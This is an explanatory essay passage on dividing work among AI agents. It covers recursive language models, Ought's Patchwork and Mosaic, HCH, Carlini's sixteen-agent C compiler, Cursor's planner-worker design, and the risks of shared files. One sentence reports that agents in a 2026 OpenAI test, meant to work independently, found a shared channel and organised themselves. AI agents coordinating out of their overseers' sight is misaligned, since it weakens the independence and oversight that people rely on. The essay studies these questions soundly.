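Recursive language models are the most direct descendants of Christiano's leader with an external memory. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab store a long text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's context window. The lead model initially sees only basic information about the text, such as its length and a short opening extract. It then writes code that searches the text, splits it and sends pieces to other model instances. The code stores their replies in other variables, and the lead model sees only short extracts of what the code prints.

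Because the calls are inside a program, a few lines of code can start thousands of them. An ordinary orchestrator is limited to a handful of calls because it has to write out each brief. To find which pairs of entries in a list belong together, the lead can have a worker label each entry and then compare the labels with ordinary code.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the lead model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls it made. They also tested a version that could run code but not call other models, which lets us separate the benefit of delegating from the benefit of keeping the text outside the context window.

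| Set-up | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | Counting categories in a long list | Finding pairs in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Code, no calls to other models | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| One level of calls | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 |
| Two levels | 66 | 92 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions because the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, were too long for its context window. Nearly all of the improvement there came from searching the documents with code, and delegation added three points. An ordinary coding agent that had the text as files did slightly better, at 94. Delegation made a large difference on the two list tasks, where almost every line affects the answer and so has to be read. Further levels of delegation helped mostly on the pairs task, but that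 test has only 20 questions, so the 18-point gain from one level to three amounts to fewer than four questions.

These results come closer to Ought's tree than most agent systems do. The model chooses how to divide the text, can divide it again at several levels, and never needs to see all of it. But labelling one entry in a list is easy, and there is an obvious way to divide the list, so it hardly matters that the workers are weak.

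Deeper recursion also has drawbacks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that models could overthink and make redundant calls, causing long delays, badly formatted output and excessive token use.

### Training a model to delegate

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to act as the lead. They trained it on 1,000 records of a far larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, leading Qwen3-8B workers. Although the records came from tasks unrelated to the tests, the training improved the small model's scores by a median of 28 per cent. They trained only the lead's role, reasoning that a good worker is much the same as a good general-purpose model.

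This differs from distillation in the skill the model learned. The model resembles H′, which learned to choose subquestions in Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiment, rather than X, which learned to answer without help. It still needs its workers for every question, so the training doesn't provide stronger workers for the next round. Amplification would also need a model trained on the group's final answers to replace the workers. The examples came from a stronger model rather than a trusted person, so even a perfect copy would not be trustworthy on that basis.

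*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how to train models in a stricter arrangement, where the model opens a new context for a subproblem, reads only that context while solving it, and passes back only the answer.

### The same task with weaker workers

A better test of whether weak parts suffice would keep the tasks and the lead the same and vary only the workers, from copies of the lead down to much smaller models. Each worker model would also attempt the tasks alone with the whole team's budget. Dividing the work makes up for weak workers if the team still does well when they can solve almost nothing alone, but not if the team's score falls as fast as theirs. The lead would need a strict token limit, or it might do the work itself. A second series should weaken the lead too, because the lead in factored cognition is also limited, such as a person with fifteen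 minutes.

Such a test might find what Christiano calls an obstruction, a boundary between weaker and stronger systems that the weaker ones cannot cross however much they are amplified.

Companies have run parts of this test to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Claude Fable 5 leading a team of cheaper Sonnet 5 workers kept 96 per cent of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46 per cent of the cost. According to Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics*, the comparison was with a team made up entirely of Fable 5 agents. If so, this is the proposed test with workers one step weaker, and the loss in performance was only 4 per cent.

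But Sonnet 5 is hardly a weak worker. It completed 81 per cent of a set of real coding tasks that Arize cites, against 87 per cent for Opus 4.8, which costs more per token. Sonnet 5 also used 1.9 times as many tokens, which made it slightly more expensive per task. The 96 per cent would mean little if Sonnet 5 could reach nearly that figure alone.

Arize also describes MinionS, a Stanford system from 2025 in which a large model writes code that hands small jobs to models running on local hardware. It kept 97.9 per cent of GPT-4o's quality. Its developers looked back at older small models and found that the system wouldn't have been viable before mid-2024, because no small model could reliably do the jobs. This is the clearest sign so far that workers can be too weak for a way of dividing tasks that works well with slightly better models, although a different lead model might have written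 easier jobs for the weaker workers.

In a study by the AI company Writer, delegation worked reliably only with the two strongest of six models. Those two scored around 0.85, while the fast, cheap models scored around 0.45. Changing the model presumably changed both the lead and the workers, so either could have caused a low score. The AORCHESTRA results suggest that a weak lead can hurt performance a lot even when the workers are strong.

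The full test wouldn't cost much. At AORCHESTRA's cost per question, 200 questions with five different workers would cost about $800. Running each worker alone and repeating the series with weaker leads might bring the total to a few thousand dollars. The questions should depend on documents written after the models' training, so that a worker can't make up for a badly divided question by already knowing the answer.

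## Messages only, or shared files, memory and tools

In the trees that Ought and Christiano proposed, workers affect each other only through questions passed down and answers passed up. In most of the successful agent teams of 2026, the agents also share something they can all change, such as a database or a folder of code. Allowing only messages slows the work, but Ought and Christiano accepted this because each answer then depends only on its question and on the worker who gave it.

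Suppose a worker receives the question "What is 300 × 5,019?" and nothing else. You can give the same question to a second worker and compare the answers, or ask the question 100 times to estimate how often workers get it wrong. You can store the answer and reuse it when the question comes up again. The question and answer also make a complete training example, because nothing else influenced the worker.

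Mistakes are easy to trace too. If the top answer in the two-level tree of Ought's thought experiment is wrong, you check the 100 replies the first person received, pick a wrong one, and check the 100 replies behind it. This takes at most 200 checks to find a worker who made a mistake, in a tree of 10,101 workers.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives another reason to use only messages, one that matters for the alignment claim. In a message-only tree, every worker can be given the same instruction, to return whatever is most helpful to the worker who asked. If workers can also cause side effects, meaning changes to things that distant workers rely on, it is less clear what doing the job well means. For example, a worker might tidy a shared document to make its own answer clearer and delete a line that another worker needed.

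### Patchwork and Mosaic

Ought built two programs for factored cognition between March and July 2018. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber wrote Mosaic, a web app, and Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote Patchwork, a command-line program meant to work out the foundations for a better Mosaic. Both give each question a separate workspace, where a worker sees the question, some notes, and any subquestions with their answers.

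In Ought's *Patchwork*, a worker can ask a subquestion, write in a scratchpad, reply, or unlock a pointer, which stands for text the worker can't yet see. Workers can pass pointers to each other without unlocking them, including pointers to answers that nobody has written yet.

Hiding content behind pointers makes stored work far more reusable. Suppose a worker is asked "How many items are in [list]?", where [list] is a pointer. The worker unlocks it and sees two more pointers, one to the first item and one to the rest of the list. The worker asks "How many items are in [rest]?" and replies "one more than [that answer]". The last worker gets an empty list and replies "zero". Patchwork assumes that a person who sees the same page again would do the same thing. No worker's action depended on what the items were, so Patchwork can now repeat these steps for any list.

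Derek Elkins took this much further with Affable, Patchwork's successor. Elkins answered questions about two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. According to Ought, Affable could then evaluate every later expression without human help.

Small details can prevent this reuse. An action stored for a page that shows 913 steps left in the worker's budget doesn't apply to an otherwise identical page that shows 912. One fix Ought suggested, which Christiano had used, was to round the budget to the nearest power of ten. A shared folder causes the same problem on a much larger scale, because a worker's answer can depend on any file it might read.

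Mosaic was the program that people used in experiments. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations used it for seven one-hour sessions, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Having a human manager hand out the work was harder than Ought had expected, so Zak Miller added automatic scheduling. Most sessions allowed 90 seconds per workspace, which made people frantic. Ought concluded that limiting how much each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters, would be better.

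Even these experiments weren't purely message-only. Participants discussed strategy in a chat and added to a shared strategy document from session to session. They needed to agree on matters such as whether to use up a time budget or return what was left, which a worker can't settle from a single question. Sharing a method departs less from the message-only setup than sharing results does, but a worker who has read the strategy document relies on more than the question.

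### Christiano's looser version

In ordinary HCH, an assistant disappears once it has answered. If you ask what a new bus route would cost and the answer is £2 million, you can't ask that assistant whether the figure includes drivers' pay. You have to start a new one, which may estimate the cost differently.

Christiano's strong HCH lets you return to an earlier state of an assistant. In a version Ought describes, starting an assistant gives you a pointer to it, and each reply comes with a new pointer to the assistant as it is after replying. The old pointers still work, so you can ask a follow-up about drivers, then use the earlier pointer to ask about fuel, and the assistant that answers about fuel won't have seen the question about drivers. OpenAI's debaters used the same idea when they questioned a saved copy of an opponent.

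*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano had no major disagreements with, describes an even looser version in which workers can message each other directly and can read and write a shared memory. This is meant to help with problems that require accumulating knowledge. People who don't know calculus would struggle to design a rocket by asking and answering questions, but they might manage if they could build up a store of results that none of them understood as a whole.

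Follow-up questions can defeat the purpose of factored cognition if one assistant answers thousands of them, because that assistant would end up with as much context as a worker who had spent weeks on the problem. Ought therefore had a different person handle each message, using the record of what the assistant had seen and done. This makes the work harder, since anything an earlier person understood but didn't write down is lost, but it keeps whatever influences the answer in the written record.

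Ought also considered things that change when used, such as a computer or a conversation with a customer. It suggested representing them with a pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who passes the pointer to an assistant loses access to it, and each message sent through it uses it up and returns a new one, so only one worker at a time can act on what it points to. Coding agents constantly face the problem of shared access because they all edit the same program.

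### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment at Anthropic early in 2026 in which sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and the computing cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. It relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

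No agent was in charge. Each one worked in its own copy of the code and followed the same routine:

1. It chose a task and claimed it by adding a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder.
2. If another agent had already claimed the task, Git rejected the second claim and the agent had to choose something else.
3. It did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.
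4. A new session started with an empty context window and chose another task.

The new session learned the state of the project from the code and from notes that earlier sessions left, including lists of failed approaches. Carlini added no other way for the agents to communicate.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different failing one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. Claiming tasks no longer divided the work, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

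Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handle the rest. If the kernel failed to run, at least one of the remaining files had exposed a bug, and the agent could narrow the search by giving more files back to GCC. Agents now worked on different files and found different bugs. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, which took further work to detect. The agents shared a folder throughout, but they made progress only once Carlini had found a way to give each of them a fairly self-contained problem.

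### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, first tried shared control and then largely gave it up. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin describes a first design in which agents of equal status coordinated through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it, and 20 agents got only as much done as two or three.

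A single shared lock limits how much the whole team can do. If each agent has to hold the lock for a third of the time a task takes, three agents are enough to keep it constantly in use, and the other 17 in a team of 20 have to wait. Carlini's agents had a separate claim file for each task, which may be why Carlini doesn't report the same delays, although the models were also different.

Cursor then let agents read the shared file freely, but rejected an agent's write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them was responsible for the hard parts.

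The next design had planners that explored the code and created tasks, and workers that carried them out. After each round, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor used this design to build a web browser from scratch. The agents wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week, with hundreds of workers running at once. Cursor didn't intend anyone else to use the browser and expected its code to have flaws.

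*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes the design Cursor eventually settled on. A planner can hand part of its job to another planner, which can do the same. Workers have no information about the larger system and don't communicate with each other. Each works on its own copy of the code and sends one report, including any concerns or unexpected findings, to the planner that assigned the work. Cursor dropped the judge. It also dropped an agent that checked and combined everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

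This structure closely resembles Ought's tree, and Cursor arrived at it after trying looser arrangements that failed. This is some evidence that workers do better when they can't all negotiate with each other, but the comparison isn't controlled, because Cursor also changed its models and prompts along the way. The workers still share the code, so each one's result depends on what hundreds of others have already added. Planners also keep receiving reports after they have finished, which is closer to strong HCH than to the simple version.

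### "Done", but the file has changed

Suppose a shop keeps its checkout calculations in one file, with prices in pounds. An orchestrator asks one subagent to take 10 per cent off orders over £100, and another to change the file from pounds to pence. Both open the file at the same time.

The first subagent adds a line that takes 10 per cent off any total above 100, runs the tests and reports "done". The second, which started from the old file, then overwrites the file with a version that has no discount line and also reports "done". Both reports were true when sent, but the shop now has no discount, and the orchestrator doesn't know this because it has read only the reports.

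Cursor's second design would have prevented this by rejecting the second save. The subagent would have had to reopen the file, and it would probably have noticed the discount line and changed 100 to 10,000.

Now suppose each subagent works on a separate copy, and Git combines the results. The edits are on different lines, so Git finds no conflict. But totals are now in pence, and the discount line still compares them with 100, so every order over £1 gets a discount. One of the shop's tests checks that a customer who buys a £50 coat pays £50. The test passes on the first copy, where the discount starts at £100, and on the second copy, which has no discount. On the combined version, the customer pays £45 and the test fails.

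A strict message-only tree would have prevented the lost edit, because neither subagent could have touched the other's work. It wouldn't have prevented the £45 coat, because the orchestrator would still have had to notice that 100 meant different things in the two edits, both of them sensible. Yan at Cognition had warned about this kind of hidden decision.

### What sharing takes away

The shared file makes the work hard to repeat. If the orchestrator sends the first brief again the next day, the new subagent finds that the file has changed, so a different result doesn't show that the first attempt was unreliable. Reusing a stored answer of "done" would be worse, since it may no longer be true.

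Workers who read the same notes are also no longer independent, which weakens voting because one error in the notes can mislead all of them at once. Telling workers to work separately doesn't guarantee independence either. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in a 2026 OpenAI test, agents that were meant to work independently found a shared channel and organised themselves.

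Finally, the messages no longer contain a full record of what happened. Someone could read both briefs and both reports without learning why the coat cost £45.

### Getting some of it back

Giving each subagent a separate Git branch restores much of the reproducibility lost when subagents share files. Git identifies each saved version of a project by a code calculated from its contents, so a brief can specify the starting version and the answer can identify the version the subagent produced. Like Patchwork's pointers, these codes refer to content that can't change. Anyone can run the subagent again from the same starting point, as long as it reads nothing else that might have changed.

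The difficulty comes when the branches are merged. Testing the combined version before it replaces the main one would have caught the £45 coat, and Carlini adopted stricter tests of this kind after new features kept breaking old ones. But Cursor's system peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour. At that rate, about 17 other changes would arrive during a one-minute run of the full tests.

When Cursor required every change to be perfectly correct, one typo could stop all work while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors in the shared code, and recommends a separate branch where an agent regularly cleans up a snapshot for release. That is reasonable for a browser, but a proof has to be free of errors. The Fermat teams could work quickly without accepting errors because Lean checks each lemma separately.

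Reports with fixed fields help too. A subagent would state which version it started from, which version it produced, which tests it ran and whether it succeeded, instead of just "done". The last field matters because workers may pass on answers they haven't read. Workers in Patchwork could do so, and Ought worried that someone would be asked "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

If a subagent's report includes the version of the project it was based on, the orchestrator can tell when the report is out of date. In a busy project, every report would be out of date almost immediately, so the orchestrator needs to know which files the result relied on and check it again only when those change. Ought proposed something similar for question trees. If an answer changed, the program would mark the workspace that used it as "stale" and ask someone to look at it again.

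Cursor addressed the missing record by logging every message, action and command output with the time, so that its engineers could replay a session. The engineers found, for example, that many agents were running the same Git command at once. But the browser run involved ten million tool calls, and a person who spent one second on each would need almost 2,800 hours. The engineers therefore used Cursor's own AI to search the logs, which means people depend on another model to read most of the record.

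These remedies work for files because files are easy to copy. An agent can't email a customer or make a payment on a separate branch and then discard the action if the tests fail. Something like Ought's uncopyable pointer, which only one worker can hold at a time, makes it clear who took such an action, but it doesn't undo a mistake.

A log that only grows is also hard to work from, as the relay players found with their ten-page documents. Lin told agents to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them. Git lets agents do this while keeping the old versions of each file. An investigator can then recover what the notes contained at any point, provided the system also recorded which version each agent read.
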